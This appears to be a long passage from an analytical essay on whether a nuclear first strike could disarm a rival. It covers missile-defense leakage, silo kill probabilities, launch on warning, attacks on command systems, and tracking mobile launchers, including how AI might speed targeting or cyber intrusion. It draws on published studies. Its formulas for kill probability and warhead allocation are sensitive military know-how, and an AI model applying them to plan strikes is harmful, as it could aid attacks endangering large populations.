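Suppose 20 warheads reach a defense that fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of destroying its target. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.8 warheads get through. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all the interceptors share a hidden fault and miss, so that all 20 warheads arrive. The overall average is then 0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 20, or 2.7. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead would stop nearly all the warheads when there is no shared fault, but the overall average would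 still be 2.0, because the extra interceptors would have the same fault.

Wilkening built this limit into his model. He wrote the chance of destroying a warhead as

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

where P(track) is the chance that the defense detects the warhead, tracks it, recognizes that it is not a decoy and passes the data to the interceptors. If any of those steps fails, every shot at that warhead is wasted, however large n is. To have an 80 percent chance of stopping ten warheads, the defense needs a P(track) of at least 97.8 percent, even with unlimited interceptors. At 99 percent it cannot meet that standard against more than 22 warheads. By the same reasoning, a 90 percent chance of stopping 1,000 warheads would need a P(track) of about 99.99 percent.

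His model still assumes that a tracking failure against one warhead is independent of failures against the others. But a faulty part in every interceptor, or a decoy that fools every radar, would affect the whole defense at once. Separate and shared failures can produce the same average leakage with very different risks. If each of the 20 warheads separately has a 10 percent chance of escaping all the interceptors through a tracking failure, an average of 2.7 warheads again get through. The chance that none gets through is only about 5 percent, but ten or more are extremely unlikely to arrive. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that one fault disables every interceptor, the chance that none gets through is 39 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 arrive.

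The same point applies to the first strike. In the 1,000-warhead case, the attacker had an 80 percent chance of sinking each submarine. If the four hunts were independent, the chance that all four submarines survived was 0.2 percent. If the attacker instead relied on a single detection method that would find either every submarine or none, the average number of surviving submarine warheads would still be 40, but the chance that all 200 survived would be 20 percent.

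Shared faults matter even more between layers, because the case for layering depends on multiplying small leakage rates. Wilkening gives the example of two layers that each stop 97 percent of warheads. If they fail independently, together they stop 99.9 percent and have about a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100. If each warhead also has a 1 percent chance of defeating both layers for the same reason, perhaps because both rely on the same tracking data, the chance of stopping all 100 falls to about 33 percent. Wilkening warned that there are few ways to test for such shared failures under realistic wartime conditions. In one of his own layered examples, common-mode errors had to stay below about 0.1 percent for the result to hold.

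Engineers face the same problem when they design safety barriers for industrial and scientific equipment. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that when barriers are individually reliable, even a small chance of a shared cause of failure can account for most of the chance that they all fail. The remedy is to use barriers that differ in what they measure, how they work and where they get their power. A missile defense could partly do this by using, for example, both infrared sensors and radars. But its layers would probably still share a command network, and they would all depend on the same intelligence about what the enemy's warheads look like.

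*Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) describes two faults of this kind in American interceptors. A newer model of kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that rams the warhead, failed its first flight test in January 2010 because workers had left out a small locking wire. In a near-repeat of the test, vibration from the vehicle's own thrusters upset its guidance system, revealing a design flaw that the missing wire had hidden. The other fault, a battery problem that affected both models in service, came to light only in 2013, when the Missile Defense Agency tested an interceptor under harsher conditions. In each case, firing more interceptors would have meant firing more with the same flaw.

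### Expected leakage and confidence in it

A leader also has to judge how far to trust the inputs. Grego distinguishes kill probability, a property of the system in given conditions, from confidence, which is how well the system's owner knows that probability. The two are easy to confuse when an official gives a single percentage.

Uncertainty about the kill probability raises the expected leakage, even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose an analyst thinks an interceptor's kill probability is equally likely to be 80 percent or 30 percent, depending on whether the enemy's countermeasures work, which averages to 55 percent. With four shots at each of 20 warheads, average leakage is close to zero at 80 percent and 4.8 warheads at 30 percent. The expected leakage is therefore 2.4 warheads, three times the 0.8 that the analyst would get by using 55 percent in the formula. Not knowing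 how well a weapon works has much the same effect as a shared fault, because if the true figure is low, it is low for every interceptor.

Wartime performance has differed from early claims by far more than this. After the 1991 Gulf War, initial claims put the Patriot system's success rate against Iraqi missiles at 96 percent, but Wilkening reports that a General Accounting Office review found evidence for only 9 percent.

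Testing can narrow the uncertainty, but only with many tests. Even if an interceptor never fails, it takes 29 successful tests to be 95 percent confident that its kill probability is at least 90 percent. Showing a kill probability of at least 99 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 tests, and 99.99 percent takes about 30,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) puts the cost of one test of the US homeland defense system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and concludes that even the dozens of tests needed for reasonable confidence are unaffordable.

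Two layers that each stop 99 percent would together stop 99.99 percent if they failed independently. Advocates of layered defense could therefore fairly reply that no single layer has to be tested to 99.99 percent, since about 600 successful tests could support the 99 percent figure for both layers. Cheaper interceptors would strengthen this argument. But testing each layer separately cannot show that the layers fail independently. The tests would also have to resemble the war, including countermeasures that the enemy has deliberately kept hidden.

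Parts of a first strike are even harder to test, because an attacker cannot rehearse a surprise attack on its rival's whole force. It has to estimate how the rival will behave, and one wrong estimate can make an entire layer fail. Suppose that in the 1,000-warhead case there is a 10 percent chance that the rival detects the attack and launches all its silo missiles before they are hit. The average number of arriving warheads then rises from 11 to about 17. More important for a leader deciding whether to attack, there is now a 10 percent chance that about 68 will arrive.

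## Checking whether silos can be destroyed before they fire

Silos are the easiest part of a nuclear force for an attacker to find. An attacker that can't destroy nearly all of them has little reason to ask whether it could destroy mobile launchers and submarines. It needs warheads that can reliably destroy a silo and that arrive before the missiles launch.

### How accuracy, yield and hardness combine

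Engineers express a silo's strength, or hardness, as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Most published estimates for modern silos run from 1,500 psi to several thousand, while about 5 psi destroys an ordinary house. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which a warhead of a given yield still destroys a silo of a given hardness. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

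kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo, since half the warheads land within that distance of the target. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, explains why accuracy matters more than yield. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, because a blast spreads in three dimensions, so doubling the yield lengthens the radius by about a quarter. Halving the CEP doubles the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, which quadruples the exponent in the formula.

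Suppose a 100-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 170 meters attacks a 2,000-psi silo, about the hardness of an American Minuteman silo. The warhead's lethal radius against this silo is also about 170 meters. The table shows what happens when the attacker or the silo's owner changes one thing.

| Change | Lethal radius | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 m | 50% |
| Double the yield, to 200 kilotons | 214 m | 67% |
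| Double the silo's hardness, to 4,000 psi | 135 m | 35% |
| Halve the CEP, to 85 meters | 170 m | 94% |
| Keep the CEP at 170 meters but raise the yield to 800 kilotons | 340 m | 94% |

An attacker that couldn't improve its accuracy would need a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same benefit as halving the CEP.

The formula is a simplification. According to Snyder, the blast usually destroys the missile by shaking the ground so hard that the missile slams into its supports, and a larger explosion pushes on the ground for longer. A silo could survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton warhead but fail at the same pressure from a one-megaton warhead. Correcting for this lowers Snyder's estimate of the chance that the most common American submarine warhead destroys a 2,000-psi silo from about 90 percent to 84 percent. The formula is also only approximate when a weapon's errors are much larger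 along its path than across it, according to *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text hosted by the US Naval Postgraduate School.

### Gains in accuracy and fuzing

During the Cold War, only land-based missiles were accurate enough to threaten silos. Submarine crews could not determine their own position precisely, and that error carried over to where the warhead landed. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better navigation and guidance have ended this limitation. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, International Security's summary of their article. If the yield and the silo stayed the same, the CEP would have to shrink to about a fifth of its former size to produce that increase under the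 formula.

The change matters for warning as well as destruction, because a submarine can fire from much closer to its target than a silo in North Dakota can. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could destroy 200 hardened silos.

Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, attribute much of the recent improvement to a new fuze, the device that decides when a warhead explodes. A warhead can destroy a silo by exploding above it as well as beside it, so each silo has a dome-shaped space over it in which a detonation is lethal. The older fuze on the W76, the most numerous American submarine warhead, set off the explosion at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path passed through the dome before exploding. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude before re-entry, compares it with the planned path,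 and chooses a height of burst inside the dome. The missile is no more accurate, but more of its near misses destroy the target.

The three analysts calculated the effect for a silo hardened to 10,000 psi, the figure they say the US military assumes for Russia's strongest silos. The lethal radius on the ground is about 100 meters, roughly equal to the missile's CEP, so a warhead with the old fuze would destroy the silo about half the time. A warhead with the new fuze would destroy it 86 percent of the time, nearly as often as three warheads with the old fuze. Against a 2,000-psi target, the new fuze raises the chance to about 99 percent.

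The US Navy received the first warheads with the new fuze in 2009. By the analysts' count, the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent within a decade. They calculated that in 2017 the United States could have aimed two W76 warheads at each of Russia's 136 silos, using 272 of the roughly 890 warheads on its submarines. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* describes the mechanism in the same way, and the government agency that maintains the warheads declined to comment.

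Outsiders still disagree about how hard Russian silos are. Snyder considers 1,500 psi the likely maximum in Russia and China, while Kristensen and his co-authors report 10,000 psi. For a wide range of assumptions, though, two American warheads that both work would probably destroy a silo, so hardness is not the main source of doubt.

### Duds, shared errors and interference

Some missiles break up, go astray or fail to launch, and some warheads fail to explode. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US planners combine accuracy and reliability in a figure called damage expectancy. They define reliability as the chance that the warhead explodes at its intended point, "excluding the effects of enemy action."

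Suppose 90 percent of the warheads in the 2017 case work and two are aimed at each of the 136 silos. On average, about seven silos would survive if they were hardened to 10,000 psi, and one or two if they were hardened to 2,000 psi. At 80 percent reliability, those averages rise to about 13 and six. Three surviving Voevoda missiles alone could deliver 30 warheads.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) is the fullest public study of what can go wrong. It examined a Soviet strike on America's 1,000 Minuteman silos, a scenario then fiercely debated in Washington. It assumed two half-megaton warheads per silo, each with a CEP of 250 meters, and then made one assumption at a time modestly worse for the attacker.

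| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every warhead works | 86% |
| 75 percent of warheads work (assumed in every row below) | 72% |
| CEP 10 percent larger than tests indicated | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent worse | 67% |
| Explosive effect 25 percent weaker | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Interference between explosions | 65% |
| Interference, and undamaged missiles launch before the second wave arrives | 56% |
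| All the technical variations at once | 45% |

Modern American warheads are far more accurate than those Soviet ones, so the same errors would reduce an attacker's success less today. The silos' hardness is still difficult to check. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that no one had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, and the last American tests in the atmosphere, in the early 1960s, produced little data above 200 psi. Planners still rely on theory, scale models and chemical explosives.

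Bunn and Tsipis also separated random misses from shared ones, which they called bias. If an attacker has the wrong position for a missile field, or an unexpected wind blows over it, every warhead sent there misses in the same direction. For their half-megaton warheads, a shared error under 100 meters hardly mattered, because the lethal radius was about 300 meters. It matters more for smaller warheads. A 100-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 90 meters has about a 92 percent chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo, but a shared error of 100 meters would cut that to about 73 percent for the whole field. Satellite mapping has made errors in a target's position much smaller since 1983. Weather over the target can still cause a shared error, and missile tests mostly take place in calmer conditions. American test warheads come down near Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll that Bunn and Tsipis say has some of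 the world's calmest weather.

Nuclear explosions can also destroy the attacker's own later warheads, an effect called fratricide. If two warheads reach a silo together, radiation from the first to explode can disable the other. If the second arrives seconds or minutes later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris, and at re-entry speed a pebble weighing a few grams can destroy it. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that the larger particles take up to 20 minutes to fall. Within about ten minutes, the clouds from explosions across a whole missile field merge into one. A missile rising slowly from its silo could pass through that cloud more safely than a descending warhead could, so if the attacker waits for the debris to clear, the surviving missiles have time to launch.

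Lieber and Press think greater accuracy has largely removed this problem. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, summarizes their reasoning. In 1985 a warhead could miss and still explode, leaving the silo working and creating a cloud that blocked the next warhead. If warheads no longer miss, the only failures are duds. A dud makes no cloud, so the second warhead can still get through, and if the first warhead explodes, the silo is destroyed and the second is unnecessary. The argument is convincing for a single silo, provided the warheads don't miss. It is weaker for a field of silos a few miles apart, where the explosion over one silo can interfere with a warhead heading for the next unless the attacker times the whole strike closely.

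### The number of silos in China

Until about 2020 China had a couple of dozen silos. In 2021 analysts studying satellite images found three large new fields in its northern and western deserts, and China now has 343 silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 686. Adding the 272 needed for Russia's silos in 2017 brings the total to 958, more than half of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, before counting any for garrisons, submarine bases, airfields or command posts.

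China does not need to fill its silos to impose this burden on an attacker. The new silos may hold no more than 160 warheads, and the Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress said China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Unless the attacker knows which silos are empty, it has to strike them all, and it would use more than four warheads for each one it destroyed. In 1983, Bunn and Tsipis found a similar problem with a third Soviet wave against the Minuteman silos, which would have used 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250.

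An attack that destroyed 96 percent of the 343 Chinese silos would leave about 14. If 160 of the 343 held one armed missile each, an average of six or seven warheads would survive. A leader unwilling to accept even one warhead landing would still need missile defenses to stop all of them.

Conventional weapons could reduce the number of nuclear warheads the attacker needs. Snyder calculated that a Tomahawk cruise missile with a CEP of three meters, burrowing into the ground beside a silo before it explodes, would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying a 1,500-psi silo. His most pessimistic assumptions, which include a CEP of four meters, lower this to 80 percent. Lieber and Press doubted such claims in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) because jamming, air defenses or bad weather can push a missile off course, and a conventional warhead leaves almost no margin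 for error. Cruise missiles could also take an hour or more to reach their targets, and a rival that noticed them could fire its own missiles before they arrived. Snyder thinks radars might miss them, but is less sure that a large attack in the middle of a war would go unnoticed.

### Is silo vulnerability new?

The journal that published the Lieber and Press article also published a four-page exchange about it. Snyder and Pelopidas (2018), in *Correspondence*, asked in their subtitle whether the supposed new era was a "new error," and Lieber and Press replied. The disagreement about silos is easier to follow in the longer works on each side.

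Snyder argues in his 2024 paper that silos are more vulnerable to conventional weapons than Lieber and Press allow, but he doubts that their vulnerability to nuclear missiles changes much. He notes that American officials worried about the nuclear threat from the 1970s and spent years studying remedies, but in the end mostly did nothing because losing the silos would not have meant losing the whole arsenal. Soviet silos were at least as exposed. He thinks the nuclear threat to silos remains mostly as it was, even though missile accuracy has kept improving.

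Lieber and Press's case also depends on the rest of the arsenal becoming vulnerable. They argue that sensors now threaten the mobile and hidden forces that once made the loss of silos tolerable, and that smaller arsenals leave fewer targets to hit. But they wrote in 2016 that many countries, given time and motivation, could make their forces much more survivable, and in a 2017 summary that the most powerful states should still be able to do so. Ludvik accepts the trend toward vulnerability but calls the argument about submarines partly speculative, because navies keep the relevant data secret.

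The calculations support Lieber and Press on hardening, since concrete no longer protects a silo against an accurate warhead that works. Snyder's point matters more for near-perfect damage limitation. An attacker gains little from destroying every silo if submarines can still fire, and it can be sure of destroying the missiles in the silos only if their owner doesn't launch them first.

### Would the silos still be full?

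Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, pointed out about Cold War forces that how much an attack can achieve depends on whether the other side rides it out or launches on warning. None of the kill probabilities above account for launch on warning.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take as little as 10. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, decide that it is real, reach the leader, get an order and send it to the crews, who then need a few minutes to fire. Kristensen and his co-authors estimated in 2017 that the United States would have about 30 minutes' warning of an attack, while Russia would have 15 or less. In the worst case, they thought, Moscow might have only seven to ten minutes before it was hit. American satellites detect a missile's exhaust as it leaves the ground, whereas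 Russia relied mainly on radars, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

Russia has since tried to close the gap. It launched six early-warning satellites of a new type between 2015 and 2022, although outside trackers believe that some have stopped working. The nuclear doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This allows him to launch on warning, before the first explosion, but doesn't commit him to it, so an attacker would have to guess what he would decide in a few minutes.

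China traditionally planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. The Pentagon says China is now moving toward what Chinese officers call early warning counterstrike, which is close to launch on warning. The December 2025 report says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Early warning doesn't help if a missile's warhead is still in storage, so the new posture would matter mainly after China had armed its silos in a crisis, which is also when an attack is most likely.

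An attacker could try to blind the radars first, but that would itself be a warning. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket whose path resembled that of a submarine missile fired to blind radars, and the alarm reached the country's leaders. The episode is usually cited as an example of how launch on warning could start a war by accident, which is a serious danger. It also suggests that Russia was watching for the first step of a disarming strike.

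Even a small chance of launch on warning matters to an attacker. In the 1,000-warhead case worked through earlier, a 10 percent chance raised the average number of arriving warheads by about half.

### Attacks on command and communications

An attacker might try to stop the order to launch instead of relying on speed alone. It could strike leaders and command posts, jam or cut communications, or interfere with the computers that carry warnings and orders. For silos, the disruption would have to last only until its warheads landed, perhaps 15 minutes. Submarines and dispersed mobile launchers could wait hours or days to fire, so the attacker would have to keep them cut off for much longer.

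Nuclear states have prepared for attacks on their command systems since the 1950s. Their most basic protection is to have several command posts, some deep underground or in aircraft, and several ways of sending an order, such as buried cables, satellites and radio at different frequencies. If a state has four independent channels and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of cutting each, the chance of cutting all four is only 81 percent. The W76's new fuze helps the attacker, though. Kristensen and his co-authors note that because the W76 can now destroy silos, the United States could aim its most powerful submarine warheads at Russia's buried command posts.

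A state can also authorize someone else to order retaliation if the leader is dead or out of contact. Britain's prime minister, for example, writes sealed instructions that each missile submarine carries. Kristensen and his colleagues thought that short warning times left Russia's leaders little choice but to delegate this authority in some form, even though this raised the risk of a mistaken launch.

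The Soviet Union built a further safeguard called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Russian officers have said still exists. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Soviet officers and designers. In his account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to decide whether to retaliate, so the system would not fire by itself as people outside the country often imagine. To retaliate, the officers would launch rockets that would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast the firing order to them. A successful strike on Moscow might therefore trigger retaliation.

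Advanced AI could make cyber operations against these systems more dangerous. It could search large amounts of code for flaws, study obscure or outdated equipment that few specialists understand, and run many intrusions at once. It might also find one flaw shared by several channels, which would remove much of the benefit of redundancy. Lieber and Press already include offensive cyber operations among the tools the United States could use against a rival's nuclear forces.

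Access would remain difficult, because nuclear command networks are largely separate from the internet and some rely on old, purpose-built equipment. The larger difficulty is knowing beforehand whether the attack would work. An attacker could test it on a replica, but the replica would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about the real system, including backups that the rival may never have used. Testing it on the live network would risk revealing it, and might convince the rival that a first strike was coming. A routine repair or change of procedure could also close the flaw by accident, and the attacker might not find out. An interceptor needs dozens of realistic tests before its owner can trust it, whereas an attack on a rival's launch orders would have had none. Even if AI greatly improved the odds of success, a leader might still be unable to tell, on the day, whether the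 rival's launch order would get through.

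## Checking whether mobile launchers can be found

Mobile launchers are easier to destroy than silos, but an attacker has difficulty knowing where they will be when its warheads arrive. A 100-kiloton warhead has to explode within about 170 meters of a 2,000-psi silo to destroy it, but it can wreck a missile truck from almost three kilometers away.

### How far a launcher can drive before the warhead arrives

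Suppose a satellite detects a launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour, and the warhead aimed at it explodes 25 minutes later. That delay includes sending down the image, recognizing the launcher, giving the order and aiming the missile, as well as the flight itself. By then the launcher could be anywhere in a circle 25 kilometers in radius, which has an area of about 1,960 square kilometers. If each warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometers, it covers about 28 square kilometers, so the attacker needs about 70 warheads to cover the circle. For a launcher moving at speed v, a delay t and a lethal radius r, the rule is

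warheads needed = (v × t / r)²

Halving the delay therefore cuts the number to a quarter, and so does halving the speed.

The figure of 70 leaves out two things. Circles must overlap to cover an area, which raises the number of warheads needed, and a heavy truck usually stays on roads, so the attacker only has to cover those, which lowers it. Li, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accounted for both in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). He assumed that each warhead, with a lethal radius r, covers an area of 2r² after overlap or, where roads are sparse, a stretch of road 2r long. For road density, he used China's average of 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer. The table applies his method to a launcher moving at 60 kilometers an hour and a lethal radius of three kilometers, with results rounded up.

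| Delay from sighting to explosion | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads, ignoring overlap | Warheads, allowing for overlap | Warheads, covering only roads at China's average density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 1,960 km² | 70 | 110 | 56 |
| 14 minutes | 616 km² | 22 | 35 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 minutes | 79 km² | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Real roads also bend, and if the distance by road is 30 percent longer than the straight line, every number in the table falls by about 40 percent.

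Li examined the DF-31, then China's newest long-range mobile missile. He assumed that the United States knew each launcher's position when it fired at it, that a submarine-launched missile took 14 minutes to arrive, and that the launcher kept moving throughout. At 20 kilometers an hour, the limit on China's poorest standard roads in hilly country, the United States would need two to four warheads per launcher. At 40 kilometers an hour it would need eight to 16, and at 90, which Li thought technically challenging for a missile truck, 40 to 80. China was expected to have about 20 of these missiles, and the United States had about 3,000 warheads on its long-range missiles. Li concluded that movement alone would not protect the DF-31s.

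China's position is now stronger. It has 132 long-range mobile launchers, and if they move at 40 kilometers an hour, Li's method estimates that destroying them would take 1,056 to 2,112 warheads, even if the attacker knew where all 132 were at the same moment. The United States has 1,770 warheads deployed for all purposes.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known attempt to find mobile launchers in wartime went badly. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Atlantic Council (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that allied aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over suspected launch areas in western Iraq, looking for launch plumes so they could hit each launcher before it escaped. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, calls the effort "largely fruitless" and says it diverted hundreds of strike sorties from other targets. The US Air Force's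 postwar Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Aircrews had reported many kills, but they may have hit decoys or ordinary trucks.

The aircraft hunting Iraq's launchers controlled the sky over open desert, far better conditions than an attacker would have over Russia or China. But two other differences favor a nuclear attacker today. First, the aircraft carried conventional weapons. If a bomb must land within 50 meters of a launcher that has had ten minutes to drive off, the formula gives 40,000 bombs, so the pilot has to find the launcher itself, while a nuclear attacker needs only an approximate position. Second, sensors have improved enormously since then. International Security's summary of the 2017 article by Lieber and Press lists better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing, but adds that finding mobile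 forces "remains a major challenge."

### Tracking launchers from orbit

Radar satellites are the main candidates for finding mobile launchers because they work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image, and traditionally worked best for stationary objects. Moving-target indication tracks vehicles by detecting the slight change in the frequency of an echo from an object that is approaching or receding.

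In 2017, Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads, calculated how much of the network modern sensors could cover, and argued that mobility no longer guaranteed the safety of launchers there. Ludvik finds the analysis impressive but points to a footnote in which they admit that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times. Aircraft off the coast or over South Korea can also see deep into North Korea without entering its airspace, but aircraft cannot see most of China from outside its airspace. Even for North Korea, the coverage estimate shows only that a launcher would be within a sensor's view, not that the attacker would recognize and track it.

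Li examined the tracking itself. He based his model on the Space Radar, a satellite constellation that the Pentagon planned to start fielding in 2015 but cancelled in 2008, and assumed 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers. Each could detect a truck-sized target 2,800 kilometers away. He then looked for ways a launcher's driver could escape tracking.

Roadside obstacles are the simplest way to hide a launcher. Li estimated that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher driving three meters from a row of three-story buildings, because the buildings block the radar whenever the satellite is low in the sky. On a tree-lined road, the chance was almost zero. A launcher also disappears from a moving-target radar when it drives at right angles to the radar's line of sight, because it is then neither approaching nor receding. Li calculated that this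 would hide a launcher traveling at 20 kilometers an hour for 36 to 100 seconds, while it covered 200 to 560 meters. The radar could pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction the operators might not know which of several trucks they had been following.

The owner could also weaken the truck's radar echo. Li proposed a box with flat sides that bounce the radar beam away from the satellite. A radar has a shorter range against a target with a weaker echo, so the attacker would need more satellites to keep the same coverage. Cutting the echo to a fifth would raise the number needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would raise it to 200. At the theoretical limit for such a box, about a thousandth of the original echo, the attacker would need 2,139. Li concluded that neither side could be confident, since the radar would often lose track of the launchers but a small force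 that it did find could not escape.

MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modeled the satellites' radar, their orbits and the attack together. He simulated how often constellations would detect launchers, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how many warheads would cover that uncertainty in strikes on a major nuclear power and on a weaker one. Tracking needed at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in all. In the late 1990s, planners had expected a US system of 24 radar satellites to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years, but Congress ended that program in 2000 because it doubted the costs and schedule. MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures, some of which states already have, would defeat the satellites, and he thought they were unlikely to put mobile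 missiles at serious risk.

Cheaper launches have made a constellation of hundreds of satellites much less far-fetched than when Li wrote. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 blog essay by Pimpale, reports that radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, that commercial ones can image moving trucks, and that the United States plans to begin launching a constellation in 2028 that would track moving vehicles continuously. Continuous tracking would greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. If a launcher drives unobserved for 30 minutes and the warhead arrives 25 minutes after that, the formula gives 336 warheads instead of 70.

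Pimpale considers launchers the easiest mobile target to find, much easier than submarines. He argues that satellites could plausibly locate nearly all launchers in the open. MacDonald disagrees mainly about the countermeasures. Pimpale accepts that the countermeasures would work and could be ready within months, but thinks an attacker could build the satellites in secret and strike before the rival had finished hiding its launchers.

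### What AI could add to the search

The clearest gain from AI would be speed. In the 25-minute example, suppose the missile flies for 14 minutes and people need the other 11 to process the image, identify the launcher and prepare the strike. If software cut those 11 minutes to one, the delay would fall to 15 minutes and the number of warheads needed would fall from 70 to 25. Even with instant processing, the attack would need 22 warheads, because the missile would still take 14 minutes to arrive. A weapon that could receive new positions in flight and steer toward them would remove that minimum, and the attack would then depend almost entirely on unbroken tracking.

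AI could also search every image instead of a sample, learn where launcher crews tend to go, and combine radar, photographs and intercepted radio signals, so a launcher hidden from one sensor might show up on another. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Inside Science, doubted that anyone could integrate so much satellite data "with very high reliability" and deliver it in time to act. AI makes the volume of data easier to handle, but reliability is a harder problem because the attacker has to be right about every launcher for hours or days.

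If the software picks the correct truck 99 percent of the time when a launcher passes through a busy junction, the chance that it is still following the launcher after 100 junctions is only 37 percent. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent increases that chance to 90 percent, but an attacker following 132 launchers would still lose track of about 13. A clear satellite photograph taken in time could correct some of these mistakes.

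False alarms also use up warheads. If the satellites observe a million trucks and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher, the attacker has 100 false targets, each needing as many warheads as a real launcher. Requiring stronger evidence before labeling a truck a launcher would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more real launchers. Decoys make this tradeoff worse because the defender designs them to look like launchers. With five convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need six times as many warheads.

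Software cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. Pimpale suggests that a state could cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and lay opaque fabric on top to block cameras. The attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust seeping through the mesh, but no one has built one sensitive enough to pick out a single truck, and the state could seal the covering or run other trucks under it. Jamming is less useful on its own because transmitting reveals the jammer's position.

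Mesh tunnels do not stop a blast, however, so an attacker who knows the route could destroy the launchers inside without finding them. If each warhead covered six kilometers, about 80 would cover a single 480-kilometer tunnel, however many launchers it held. The owner would need many routes, or tunnels through solid rock. A force designed to be cheap and mobile would then have become expensive and fixed, which is why Pimpale compares it to the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned.

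### Launchers in garrison and launchers on alert

All of this matters only if the launchers have left their bases. China and Russia keep most of theirs in garrison in peacetime, although Russian units regularly leave for field exercises. If China's 132 launchers were parked in 11 garrisons of 12 each, an attacker using four warheads per garrison would need 44 warheads. Li's method gives one or two thousand for the same launchers moving at 40 kilometers an hour.

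Warning could let launchers escape even a surprise attack on their garrisons. If China detected a launch within four minutes and its crews started driving within another five, they would have about five minutes on the road before a submarine missile arrived. At 60 kilometers an hour they would be five kilometers away, outside the three-kilometer lethal radius, and the attacker would have to hit the surrounding roads as well. But crews in peacetime are unlikely to be that ready, so a surprise attack on garrisons probably would destroy most launchers. Most Chinese launchers that did leave would not be carrying warheads.

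For this reason Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. But a state that wants to coerce its rival has to make the rival aware of the danger, and the rival can then disperse its launchers. A crisis that leads to war gives the rival the same chance. Li warned that if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States could track their launchers, they might start moving them with warheads on board. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all spending sharply more on finding mobile missiles, and warns that more dangerous crises could follow.

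The peacetime attack also requires the attacker to know every garrison. AFP's *North Korea has 'undeclared' ICBM base near China border* (2025) reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) identified a base 27 kilometers from China that North Korea had never acknowledged and that probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles and their launchers. Even after a building is found, its purpose can be uncertain. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts studying images of new North Korean shelters near the border with South Korea thought the shelters were probably for rocket launchers, but had seen no weapons there.

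Some garrisons are also well protected. The Korea Daily's *North Korea Expands Underground Missile Sites Placed Close to China* describes an older base with 12 tunnels, six of them for storing an estimated 30 to 36 medium-range missiles. An attacker would have to collapse the tunnels or seal every entrance, and make sure no crew dug its way out.

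## Checking whether submarines at sea can be tracked

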